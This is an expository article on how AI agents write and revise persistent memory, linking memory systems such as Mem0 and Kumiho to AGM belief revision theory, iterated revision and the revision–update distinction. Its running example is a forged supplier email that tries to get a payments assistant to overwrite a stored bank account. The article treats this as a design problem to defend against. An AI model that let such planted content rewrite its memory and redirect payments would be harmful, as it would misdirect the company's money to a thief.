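# Contradiction and extension when AI agents revise their own persistent memory

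## How an agent writes and rewrites its own memory

A language model is a program that continues a given text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. It reads an instruction, issues a command (a search, a file edit, a bank transfer), reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task. Many agents also have a persistent memory, a store outside the model, such as a folder of text files or a database, that they read and write across sessions. Each item in the store, such as a fact, a preference or a lesson from an earlier attempt, is called an entry. The agent writes most of the entries itself as it works, and some of its changes conflict with what the store already holds.

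An agent needs a store because its model can draw only on its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, and on the text in its context window, the limited stretch of input it processes at once. That text is gone when the session ends. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, describe agents as "stateless across sessions by default". A coding assistant that spends an hour finding a required build flag, for example, has to find it again in the next session.

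Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mem0* that longer context windows only delay the problem, because months of conversation outgrow any fixed limit and the one relevant fact may be buried in thousands of unrelated words. Summarizing old history to make it fit can lose information. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent told on its first day never to call the production database directly. After a week of repeated summaries, a rare instruction like that tends to drop out.

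A separate store improves results on at least some tasks. Jayaram's group ran the same agent with and without a store of guidelines drawn from earlier runs on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. With the store, the share of single tasks completed rose from 69.6% to 73.2%, and the share of scenarios in which the agent completed every task rose from 50.0% to 64.3%. The group treats these figures as early evidence of feasibility.

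### The memory cycle

Suppose a payments assistant pays a company's suppliers, and its memory store contains the entry "The supplier's bank account ends in 4471." The supplier sends an email that mentions, among other things, that it invoices monthly. The assistant reads the email, pays what is due and replies. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides what the memory system does next into formation, evolution and retrieval, and the design that Chhikara's group published is a fairly straightforward example of all three.

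Formation starts when a model reads the latest exchange, the ten messages before it and a summary of the conversation, then lists the facts worth keeping, such as "The supplier invoices monthly." Later steps can use only what the model lists. A prompt printed in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) instructs the model to be thorough because "missing a fact means it's lost forever." But Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* that a system that stores too much turns passing remarks into lasting beliefs about the user.

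Next, the system looks for stored entries that bear on the new fact. It cannot search by exact words, since "invoices monthly" and "sends a bill every four weeks" share none. It uses embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts about similar things get lists pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists. For a query q and an entry m it is

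cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

where q · m multiplies the lists number by number and adds up the products, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. With only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0. The system ranks the entries by this score and takes the top few. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) adds a weight for how important each entry is, but notes that conventional systems weigh all entries equally.

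In the design of Chhikara and colleagues, a language model receives the new fact along with the ten closest entries and picks one of four operations. ADD creates a new entry when the store holds nothing equivalent. UPDATE adds detail to an existing entry. DELETE removes an entry that the new fact contradicts. NOOP, for "no operation," leaves the store unchanged. The sentence about monthly invoices would normally lead to ADD. The choice depends on the model's reading of a few sentences rather than on a fixed rule. Oddly, the DELETE branch in the published pseudocode only removes the contradicted entry, so the new fact gets into the store only if some other step adds it.

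A write is any proposed change to memory that adds, alters or removes an entry. Designs name these writes differently, and "update" is the least reliable name. The prompt in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* uses UPDATE for a fact that replaces an old one and has no DELETE. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) uses "supersede" for contradictions and "update" for added detail, but instructs the model to choose "update" when in doubt and, when it does, to preserve every detail of the old statement. If the model fails to recognize a contradiction, it would then merge the new statement into the entry it contradicts. In *Agentic Memory* (2026), the agent calls memory operations itself, as tools, during its task.

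The system retrieves the memory later, perhaps after several weeks, when a clerk asks the assistant to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The new session starts with nothing from the old one, so the system computes an embedding of the request, fetches the closest entries and pastes them into the context window. The assistant reads "account ends in 4471" in the retrieved text and pays that account.

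An agent can resolve a conflict between entries when it writes a new fact to the store or when it reads the store to answer a question. Systems that keep every entry and only search them leave conflicts to read time, when the model has to choose between two values, often with little information to help it decide. In Yadav's tests in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), a small model answering from such a store gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Chhikara's group instructs the answering model to prefer the most recent entry when entries conflict. This is a sensible default for facts that change, but it works poorly when the most recent entry is false.

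### Weights, records, entries and instructions

The entry about account 4471 is one of several kinds of information that shape what the assistant does. Its general knowledge of invoices and banks is stored in the model's weights. Du notes that facts in the weights are hard to inspect, delete or change, which is why most deployed agents keep what they learn while working in an external store.

Raw records of past sessions, such as emails, transcripts and tool logs, can accumulate without contradicting each other because they only record what was written or done. Contradictions arise when a system turns these records into entries that state beliefs. "An email of 3 March gave the supplier's account as ending in 9038" stays true even if the email was forged, but the entry "The supplier's account ends in 9038" may then be false. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*,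 gave their agents an append-only log of events and a separate file for knowledge, beliefs and techniques. Keeping the original records also allows later checking. Jayaram and colleagues store short summaries for searching and keep the full text, so that an agent can go back to it when a summary lacks detail.

People also write instruction files for agents, such as the AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files that coding agents read. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview for teams that build agents, stresses that a convention approved by a project's maintainers has a different status from something an agent inferred while working, and that mixing the two can give the agent's inference more authority than it should have. For example, the company's instructions might require a phone call before any change of bank details. If the assistant once noted "this supplier does not need a call" in the same file,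 later sessions could mistake that guess for company policy.

### Why a wrong entry outlasts a wrong answer

A wrong answer does its damage once, unless someone acts on it or writes it down. A wrong entry returns whenever a request resembles it, and it can influence what the agent writes next. Du puts the loop into two equations:

a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)

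At step t, the model π chooses an action a_t based on the current input x, whatever the search R returns from the memory M_t, and the agent's goals g. The update process U then builds the next state of the memory, M_{t+1}, from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback o and any reward r. A false entry in M_t can therefore distort a_t, which in turn affects M_{t+1}. For example, an agent that wrongly concludes that some software call always fails will stop making the call, and so will never see the success that would prove it wrong.

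Cloos and colleagues observed something close to this when they left thirteen copies of an agent on a small simulated island for thirty hours each, wiping the context every hour so that only the files carried over. One agent wrote down, falsely, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders. When the researchers erased every mention of the belief and ran the agent again, its towers grew significantly taller. The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, but errors were not always permanent. One agent recorded that a certain rock could not be placed, and learned otherwise only because it happened to try again at a greater height.

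Errors can also multiply when an agent looks up past tasks as examples to follow. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce a very similar output, mistakes included. If the system also stores a flawed output, the agent has two bad examples to draw on for the next similar task. An agent that answered questions about health records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 correct examples, 13.0% when it stored every task it attempted, and 38.9% when it stored only its successful attempts. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but for a third agent, which classified network attacks, storing everything made almost no difference. The filter behind the best results compared each attempt with the known right answer, which a working agent does not have.

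*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that only keeps affecting behavior from one that the agent also writes to memory again. In the second case, a faulty rule shapes what the agent does, and the lesson it draws from the result repeats the fault. Deleting the original rule would leave that lesson in memory.

Contrary evidence does not reliably correct such errors either. In a run reproduced in *KEEPER* (2026), the agent's memory recorded that it was in a bathroom with a metal pot full of an unknown substance, but it was in a kitchen and the pot was empty. The next update corrected the room and kept the claim about the pot. That claim survived several more updates, although the agent repeatedly observed an empty pot, which clearly contradicted it. Later the memory had the wrong room again. This is a single run, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

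### Extension and contradiction

A write is an extension if it is consistent with everything in the store, so no old entry has to be removed. For example, the payments assistant can store "The supplier invoices monthly" and leave the entry about account 4471 unchanged. If a second email gives the supplier's account as ending in 9038, storing that is a contradiction, because the new entry and the old one cannot both be true. This depends on the background knowledge that the supplier takes payment into a single account. Belief revision theory defines both ideas formally, but these informal definitions are enough to show the difficulty.

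The second email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks. It may also come from a thief who has got into the supplier's mailbox and wants the next payment. The text would look the same in both cases, so reading it more closely cannot show who sent it.

Similarity search also can't resolve a conflict, or even reliably detect one. Yadav compared new facts with a stored original and found an average cosine similarity of 0.812 for facts that contradicted it and 0.800 for restatements. The sample was small (22 contradictions and 32 restatements, with one embedding model), so the gap between the averages means little. The more important result is that the two sets of scores overlap, so a score doesn't reliably show whether a new fact contradicts the original or restates it. A contradiction may change only one detail of a sentence, such as 4471 to 9038, while a paraphrase may change most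 of the words. The search will usually find the entry that a new fact contradicts, but a separate step has to determine that the two disagree and which to believe.

The assistant can keep a belief it should drop, so that when the supplier really has changed accounts, the next payment goes to the old one. It can also drop a belief it should keep, and pay a thief. An assistant that never changed an account number would make only the first error, and one that believed every email would make only the second.

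Distorting a memory and losing one can both cause a model to fail when it needs that memory. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised a model's failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing a valid memory raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed it. These figures measure the effect of an error when the memory matters, not how often errors happen. Deleting a doubtful entry can also cause problems. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents that differed in a single record and found that removing a corrupted record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task.

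Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested six systems on 56 short episodes. They measured error rates separately for episodes where a system should have accepted a valid update and episodes where it should have kept what it had. The questions also covered where a fact came from and when it changed, so the rates include more than wrong current values. Cognee leaned toward keeping old information, with error rates of 25.0% where it should have updated and 11.6% where it should not have. A-MEM leaned slightly the other way, at 8.9% and 14.3%. Mem0 did badly on both, at 71.4% and 45.5%, so a system that often fails to accept real changes is not necessarily better at resisting false ones.

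## Adding and replacing beliefs in the theory of belief revision

Long before AI agents had memory stores, logicians studied when a new belief can be added to the old ones and when it requires removing some of them. Their standard theory, AGM, comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Alchourrón and Makinson had worked on changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors on how belief change relates to "if" sentences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and its descendants still form the core of the field. The theory distinguishes extension from contradiction exactly, but gives much less help in choosing which old belief to remove.

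### Belief sets and three operations

AGM represents what an agent believes as a set K of sentences in a formal language. Letters such as p and q stand for sentences, ¬p for "not p", p → q for "if p then q", and p ∨ q for "p or q, or both". For any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. K is a belief set if K = Cn(K), meaning every consequence of K is already in K. Suppose the payments assistant believes that the supplier uses only one account, which ends in 4471. Its belief set then also contains "The supplier's account does not end in 9038", although nobody wrote that down.

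No real agent can store such a set, because it is infinite. Isaac Levi, a philosopher who built much of the framework in the 1970s, read K as the sentences an agent is committed to believing, whether or not it has ever thought of them. On that reading, the memory store is a short list of sentences, and K is everything the list commits the agent to believing.

Three operations change K:

- Expansion, K+p, adds p and removes nothing. Its definition is K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
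- Contraction, K÷p, removes p without adding anything.
- Revision, K*p, adds p and removes whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Contraction takes more than deleting a sentence. If K contains p and p → q, then q still follows from them after it is deleted. The 1985 paper therefore defines contraction using the largest subsets of K that do not imply the unwanted sentence, called remainders. In partial meet contraction, a selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs that all the selected remainders share.

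Revision can then be built out of the other two operations by the Levi identity:

K*p = Cn((K÷¬p) ∪ {p})

The agent first contracts by ¬p, so that p can be added without contradiction, and then adds p and draws the consequences. To accept that the supplier's account ends in 9038, the assistant must first stop believing that it doesn't. That means giving up either the entry about 4471 or the assumption that there is only one account.

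### The six basic postulates

Gärdenfors also stated conditions that any rational revision should meet, whatever procedure produces it. These are the six basic ones.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K*p = Cn(K*p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K*p | The agent believes the new sentence afterwards. |
| Inclusion | K*p ⊆ K+p | The agent believes nothing afterwards that does not follow from its old beliefs together with p. |
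| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K+p ⊆ K*p | If the old beliefs do not rule p out, the agent gives up none of them. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K*p | Revision never produces a contradiction unless p is one by itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K*p = K*q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |

An operation satisfies all six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet revision, meaning it can be built from a partial meet contraction using the Levi identity.

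Success is the most controversial of the six postulates because it requires the agent to believe whatever it is told. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) points out that a language model should ignore some information altogether, but basic AGM does not allow this.

### When revision is only addition

Inclusion and Vacuity together settle what happens when new information fits with the old. Suppose that K does not contain ¬p.

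1. By Inclusion, K*p ⊆ K+p.
2. By Vacuity, K+p ⊆ K*p.
3. Each set contains the other, so K*p = K+p.
4. Since K+p is Cn(K ∪ {p}), it contains all of K. Every old belief therefore survives.

The Stanford Encyclopedia writes the equality in step 3 directly into Vacuity, which comes to the same thing.

Now suppose K contains ¬p and p is not self-contradictory. The success postulate requires K*p to contain p, and the consistency postulate requires K*p to be consistent, so the revision removes at least ¬p. A write p is a contradiction if ¬p ∈ K and an extension otherwise.

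The test applies to K, which includes everything that follows from the entries, not just the entries themselves. An assistant that searched its notes for the sentence "The supplier's account does not end in 9038" would find nothing and might conclude that the new number could be added without conflict. AGM also treats p as new information about a world that has not changed. If the supplier has actually moved to another bank, logicians call the change updating rather than revision, and different rules apply.

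### Logic alone does not choose what to give up

Suppose the payments assistant believes that an invoice was approved (p) and that if it was approved, the company paid it on Friday (p → q). It therefore believes that the company paid it on Friday (q). Then the bank statement shows no such payment (¬q). By the Levi identity, the assistant has to contract by q before it can add ¬q, and there are three ways to contract.

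It can keep the rule and give up the approval. Since p → q and ¬q together imply ¬p, it then believes that the invoice was never approved. It can keep the approval and give up the rule, in which case it believes that someone approved the invoice and the payment did not go out. Or it can give up both and believe only that there was no payment on Friday. (It could also refuse to believe the bank statement, but Success forbids that.)

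All three results satisfy all six postulates. They are closed and consistent and contain ¬q, and Vacuity does not apply because the old beliefs ruled ¬q out. Inclusion requires only that each result be a subset of K+¬q. That set contains both q and ¬q, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so it contains every sentence and any result satisfies Inclusion.

*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a more complex example. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that the two are compatriots. It then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Dropping any one of the three old beliefs restores consistency, and their logical form gives no reason to drop one rather than another.

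As the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, the postulates allow an operation that returns Cn({p}) whenever p contradicts K, so the agent keeps only the new sentence and its logical consequences. A payments assistant built on this principle could respond to one changed account number by erasing its records on every supplier, without breaking any basic postulate. Rohit Parikh and others have proposed further conditions that confine a change to beliefs related to the new sentence. These conditions are compatible with AGM but not part of it.

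### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent rank its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how useful each one is in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. A law of nature explains far more than a single observation does, so an agent that must give up one of them should generally give up the observation.

Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q", and p < q if p is strictly less entrenched. The ranking has to obey a few rules. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because an agent cannot give up q and hold on to p. And a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its weaker half. Given such a ranking, and leaving aside the case where q is a logical truth, a belief r survives the removal of q under this condition:

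r ∈ K÷q if and only if r ∈ K and q < (q ∨ r)

This is enough to decide the invoice example. The disjunction q ∨ (p → q) is equivalent to p → q, so the rule p → q survives if q < (p → q). The approval p survives if q < (p ∨ q). But q is equivalent to the conjunction of p → q and p ∨ q, so it is exactly as entrenched as the lower-ranked of the two. Their ranking therefore determines which of the three outcomes that logic left open occurs. If p → q ranks higher, the assistant keeps the rule and drops the approval. If p ∨ q ranks higher, it keeps the approval and drops the rule. If they tie, it drops both.

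AGM is much less helpful about where the ranking comes from. Almeida and Casals note that the theory gives limited guidance on how to obtain one from users, data or experts. The essay *Belief Revision* allows that these rankings might simply reflect personal preferences. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) reports that there have been many attempts to set standards for which beliefs to give up, but that no single theory is accepted. It also notes that AGM covers only full belief, where an agent either believes a sentence or does not. Under AGM, the assistant cannot hold "The account ends in 9038" with 60% confidence while it waits for someone to phone the supplier.

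### Belief bases

A memory store is finite, and most of its logical consequences are of no interest. If the assistant believes that the account ends in 4471, its belief set also contains "The account ends in 4471 or the moon is made of cheese." Sven Ove Hansson and others developed the theory for belief bases to separate real beliefs from such by-products. A belief base is a set of sentences that need not contain its own consequences. The agent holds each sentence in the base as a belief in its own right, and a derived belief disappears once it loses its support.

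Two agents with the same beliefs can revise them differently in response to the same information if they hold those beliefs on different bases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for the subsidy, but Bob now expects her not to. For an agent's memory, this means that the form of an entry matters as well as its content. If a summary replaces Bob's reasons with Abe's bare facts, it looks accurate when the agent writes it but leads to a different conclusion after the next revision.

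Belief bases also handle inconsistency better than belief sets. The only inconsistent belief set is the set of all sentences, so a belief set that becomes inconsistent no longer separates what the agent believed from what it didn't. A base that holds the conflicting values 4471 and 9038 still has its other entries intact, and the agent can repair it. The agent can even revise a base by adding the new sentence first and removing its negation afterwards, which Hansson calls external revision. A memory system that stores a new fact immediately and resolves conflicts later works in roughly this way.

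### The dispute over Recovery

Contraction has six basic postulates of its own, and one of them, Recovery, is the most debated in the field:

K ⊆ (K÷p)+p

According to the Recovery postulate, an agent that gives up p and then accepts p again should get back everything it believed before. This is plausible for someone who stops believing that there is a dollar in her pocket and then finds it there. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a case where Recovery is implausible. A reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend then tells her that the book is a novel, so she gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child at all. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Under Recovery, she must again believe that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, even though her only evidence for this was the novel.

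This happens because the belief set is closed under logical consequence. Since the reader believed that Cleopatra had a son, her belief set also contained "If Cleopatra had a child, she had a son." That conditional does not help imply that Cleopatra had a child, so a contraction that removes as little as possible keeps it. When the reader again comes to believe that Cleopatra had a child, that belief and the conditional together imply that she had a son. In a belief base, the conditional is not a separate entry, so it disappears along with the belief in the son.

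Hansson's theory of belief bases replaces Recovery with Relevance, which lets an agent drop a belief only if that belief, combined with others it held, helped to imply the sentence it is giving up. For closed belief sets, no one has found a good way to avoid Recovery. The best-known attempt, severe withdrawal, strangely makes some beliefs depend on unrelated ones. If a scholar believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also giving up the other.

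The dispute over recovery makes no difference to revision. When an agent revises by p, it first removes ¬p and then adds p. The disputed beliefs that remain after the removal are conditionals of the form "if ¬p, then something", which all follow trivially from p. Recovery matters when an agent deletes an entry, adds nothing in its place, and later learns the deleted fact again.

### Repeated revision

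An agent that runs for weeks revises its beliefs many times, and the AGM postulates cover only a single step. They take one belief set and one new sentence and constrain the result. They do not constrain the entrenchment ranking that the agent will need for the next revision, so it could be completely different from the old one. Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that this permits improper responses to sequences of observations, and they added four postulates:

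- DP1: if q implies p, then (K*p)*q = K*q.
- DP2: if q implies ¬p, then (K*p)*q = K*q.
- DP3: if K*q implies p, then (K*p)*q implies p.
- DP4: if K*q does not imply ¬p, then (K*p)*q does not imply ¬p.

DP1 covers a vague report followed by a more precise one. An agent that hears "The supplier has changed banks" and then "The supplier has moved to a bank in Leeds" should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second report. A report that contradicts the previous one cancels it under DP2. DP3 and DP4 ensure that hearing p before q never leaves p less credible than hearing q alone would.

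DP2 matters for memory stores because it can require an assistant to restore a belief it has replaced. Suppose the assistant believes an account number ends in 4471, accepts a forged email giving 9038, and then learns by phone that the number does not end in 9038. Its original beliefs already implied this, so without the forged email the call would have changed nothing. DP2 therefore requires the assistant to return to its original beliefs, including 4471, which it cannot do if it deleted the old number when the email came in.

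DP2 can also remove too much. If the email gave a new account number and a new telephone number, and the assistant accepted both as a single sentence, the phone call contradicts the whole sentence, so DP2 removes the telephone number too. That is right if the email was forged, but wrong if it was genuine and contained a typo in the account number. Logicians have proposed many ways to adjust the ranking after each revision, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports wide disagreement about which are adequate.

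### What a consistency check costs

To tell an extension from a contradiction, an agent must determine whether ¬p follows from K, or equivalently whether the store and p can all be true together. In propositional logic, where sentences are built from simple statements with "not", "and", "or" and "if", this is the satisfiability problem. Twenty simple statements can be true or false in about a million combinations, and forty in about a trillion. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a given combination makes all the sentences true, but no known method finds such a combination quickly in every case. Establishing a contradiction means proving that no such combination exists, which is the complementary problem and is co-NP-complete. Almeida and Casals give the same worst-case rating for AGM revision as a whole. Modern solvers often handle large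 practical cases quickly, so the worst case limits what can be guaranteed more than it limits everyday use.

First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which a store needs to express a rule like "Every supplier has exactly one account." Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every set of first-order sentences whether it is consistent. A program can search for a contradiction and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search may never end.

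A designer can avoid these costs by storing only very simple sentences, though the check then covers less.

### A memory store built on the postulates

*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) takes this approach with Kumiho, a memory system for agents. Young Bin Park writes for Kumiho Inc., which offers the system as a cloud service, so the claims come from the vendor.

Kumiho stores each memory as an item with a chain of versions that no one can alter. A movable tag, such as "current", points to one version, and the agent's belief base is the content of all the tagged versions. In Park's example, a client who used to prefer warm tones now prefers cool ones. The system writes a new version, links it to the old one with an edge labeled "Supersedes", and moves the tag. It can also follow a link to the client's earth-tone palette, which depended on the old preference, and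 flag it for review. To contract the belief base, the system removes a tag or hides an item from search. It deletes nothing from the graph, so an operator can restore an earlier state by moving the tag back.

Park argues that these operations satisfy all the basic revision postulates except Closure, which does not apply to a base. Park argues that they also satisfy two of Hansson's conditions, Relevance and Core-Retainment. Whether they satisfy two supplementary postulates on conjunctions remains open, because proving this would require an entrenchment ranking, which Park does not construct. Park considers ranking beliefs by how recent they are, how many other beliefs depend on them, or a confidence score from a language model. None of these is obviously right, and Park suggests that different kinds of belief may need different rankings. A client's latest statement should probably decide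 a question of taste, but ranking account numbers by recency would favor a number from a thief's email over the correct one stored earlier.

The proofs use a very simple logic. Every stored belief is a triple of an item, a property and a value, such as "color-pref, summary, warm tones", and every triple is logically independent of every other. Consistency is trivial to check because no two triples can contradict each other, but this means that "warm tones" and "cool tones" do not contradict each other, and neither do 4471 and 9038. Park acknowledges that the logic cannot express a rule such as "at most one active preference per topic". Without that rule, the client example contains no contradiction, so Vacuity requires the system to keep both preferences. Kumiho drops the old one, which is sensible, but the conflict that justifies dropping it cannot be expressed in the logic Park uses to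 prove the postulates.

Recovery, which Park rejects on principle, raises a similar difficulty. Park's argument uses a single version containing three beliefs, A, B and C. Removing A takes the tag off the whole version, so B and C are removed too, and adding A again does not bring them back. But B and C are independent of A and never helped to imply it, so dropping them violates Relevance. Park concedes in the proof that adding B does not entail A, but counts Relevance as satisfied because the two were stored together, which is a weaker condition than Hansson's. If each version held only one triple, which Kumiho also supports, Relevance would hold. But then removing A and adding it again would restore everything, so Recovery would hold too. With independent triples, a system therefore cannot satisfy Relevance while violating Recovery.

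Park also ran an automated test of 49 scenarios covering seven postulates. Each scenario started with an empty graph, stored some beliefs, revised or removed them, and checked the result. Some were meant to be difficult, with ten revisions in quick succession or items named both "color" and "colour". All 49 passed, which is good evidence that the software carries out its own operations correctly. The test doesn't show whether the system can recognize a contradiction in ordinary language, because the formal operation starts only after the agent has decided which item the new fact belongs to.

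The live system also departs from Park's definitions, which exclude untagged versions from what the agent retrieves. In one case, a user gave blue as a favorite color and changed it to black two days later. Kumiho created the new version and moved the tag as designed, but a later search for "favorite color" returned both versions and ranked blue (4.70) above black (3.27). The deployed agent relies on an instruction in its prompt to prefer the newer memory.

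### Whether language models obey the postulates

In most memory systems, a language model decides what to change without using a formal operator. *AGM-Bench* tests how well models do this by AGM's standards, using 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios of controlled logical complexity. In each scenario, a model receives new and possibly contradictory information and has to update its conclusions. The benchmark checks Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, the Darwiche–Pearl postulates for repeated revision, and Preservation, which requires unrelated beliefs to stay the same.

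All seven models in the study satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates, accepting the new information without contradicting themselves. But all systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation, changing more than they had to. Over several revisions, they kept information that had been withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Compared with ordinary chat models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering, did better on single revisions but got worse faster over a series. Both date from early 2025, so the size of these errors may well differ in current models.

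Failures of Preservation are probably the most worrying for an agent's memory. If an agent records a new account number but also changes an unrelated payment deadline in the same rewrite, it will seem to have handled the update well, because the account number is correct and is the only fact anyone is likely to check.

*DeltaLogic* finds the opposite fault in some small models. It takes logic problems from two existing collections, makes a minimal change to the premises and asks again. On a subset of 30 episodes, Qwen3-1.7B got 67% right before the change and 47% after it. When the right answer changed, the model kept its old one 60% of the time. The larger Qwen3-4B fell similarly, from 65% to 45%, while Phi-4-mini fell only from 95% to 85%. Thirty episodes are too few for precise figures, but the drop in all three models suggests that being good at drawing conclusions from fixed premises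 does not guarantee being good at revising those conclusions when the premises change.

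## What counts as a contradiction and what counts as an extension

In a formal language, every write either contradicts the store or extends it. Notes in ordinary English are harder to sort. Suppose an assistant has stored "The user is vegetarian" and then reads "The user had steak last night." The user may have stopped being vegetarian, made one exception, or never been vegetarian at all, and each case calls for a different change to the store.

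### Kinds of conflict

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish three types of conflict: a newer state replaces an older one, a user corrects something the system got wrong, or two states seem to conflict but hold in different contexts. They warn against always keeping the newest entry. That rule works for a change of address, but it would let "prefers tea in the evening" replace "prefers coffee in the morning". Exceptions to a generalization and disagreements that the agent cannot settle are two further kinds of conflict that need separate treatment.

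| Kind | Definition | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The old entry was false from the start. | The store gives a client's birthday as 4 May, and the client says it is 5 April. | Stop using the old entry and recheck whatever the agent did because of it. |
| Change of state | The old entry was true and no longer is. | A client has moved from Leeds to York. | Make the new entry current and keep the old one with an end date. |
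| Difference of scope or context | Both entries are true, under different conditions. | A user wants formal emails to clients and informal ones to colleagues. | Keep both and write the condition into each. |
| Exception to a generalization | The old entry holds as a rule, and the new one reports a case where it failed. | A supplier that delivers on Mondays came once on a Wednesday. | Keep the rule, record the exception, and reconsider the rule if exceptions pile up. |
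| Unsettled disagreement | At least one entry is false, and nothing available shows which. | Two stock lists give different counts for the same shelf on the same day. | Keep both with their sources, and check before acting on either. |

An agent has reason to retire an old entry only when the new one corrects it or records a change of state. When two entries differ in scope, or one is an exception to the other, adding the missing condition removes the conflict, so these cases are extensions that were worded carelessly. An unsettled disagreement is a genuine contradiction, but the agent would be guessing if it removed either entry.

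Corrections and changes of state are easy to confuse because both leave the same current value in the store, but they imply different things about the past. If a supplier's old account number was a typing error, every earlier payment went to the wrong account and the company has to recover the money. If the supplier changed banks last week, the earlier payments went to the right account. A system that overwrites the number doesn't record which of these happened.

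### Revision and update

Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished revision from update for logical databases in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). In their terms, revision takes in new information about a world that has not changed. Update changes the database to reflect a change in the world, such as an employee getting a 5% raise or a robot moving something. They argued that no single set of postulates suits every application, and that the AGM postulates need drastic changes before they can describe update.

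The standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia also uses, concerns a table. The agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. That leaves two possible situations:

- A: the book is there and the magazine is not.
- B: the magazine is there and the book is not.

The agent then learns that the book is on the table. If this describes the same moment as the earlier information, the agent performs a revision, which rules out B. Only A is left, so there is no magazine.

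Now suppose someone has since put the book on the table. This calls for an update, in which the agent works out what each situation would have become. A stays as it was, and B turns into a new situation, C, with both the book and the magazine on the table. The agent can't tell whether it is in A or C, so it knows that the book is there but not whether the magazine is.

Katsuno and Mendelzon's general rule does the same for any store K and new sentence p:

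Mod(K ⋄ p) = ⋃ { closest(w, p) : w ∈ Mod(K) }

Mod(K) is the set of situations in which everything in K is true, and closest(w, p) is the set of situations that make p true and otherwise differ least from w. The rule finds the closest p-situations for each situation in Mod(K) separately, then collects the results. Revision looks for the p-situations closest to K as a whole, so it can discard B. *Reasoning about Action and Change* (Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) works through the same steps for a basket that holds either an apple or a banana. If we learn that it holds no banana, we can conclude that it holds an apple. If we learn instead that someone has taken out the banana, if there was one, the basket may now be empty.

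The new sentence about the book is consistent with the store in both versions of the story, so by the AGM test it is an extension and every old belief should survive, including "not both". Update drops that belief anyway. Checking whether ¬p follows from the store can therefore miss a change of state when entries are undated. Suppose the payments assistant has noted that exactly one of its two approvers, Ana and Ben, is away, and Ana then leaves on holiday. If the assistant treats this as news about the same moment, it will conclude that Ben is at his desk and send him the invoice.

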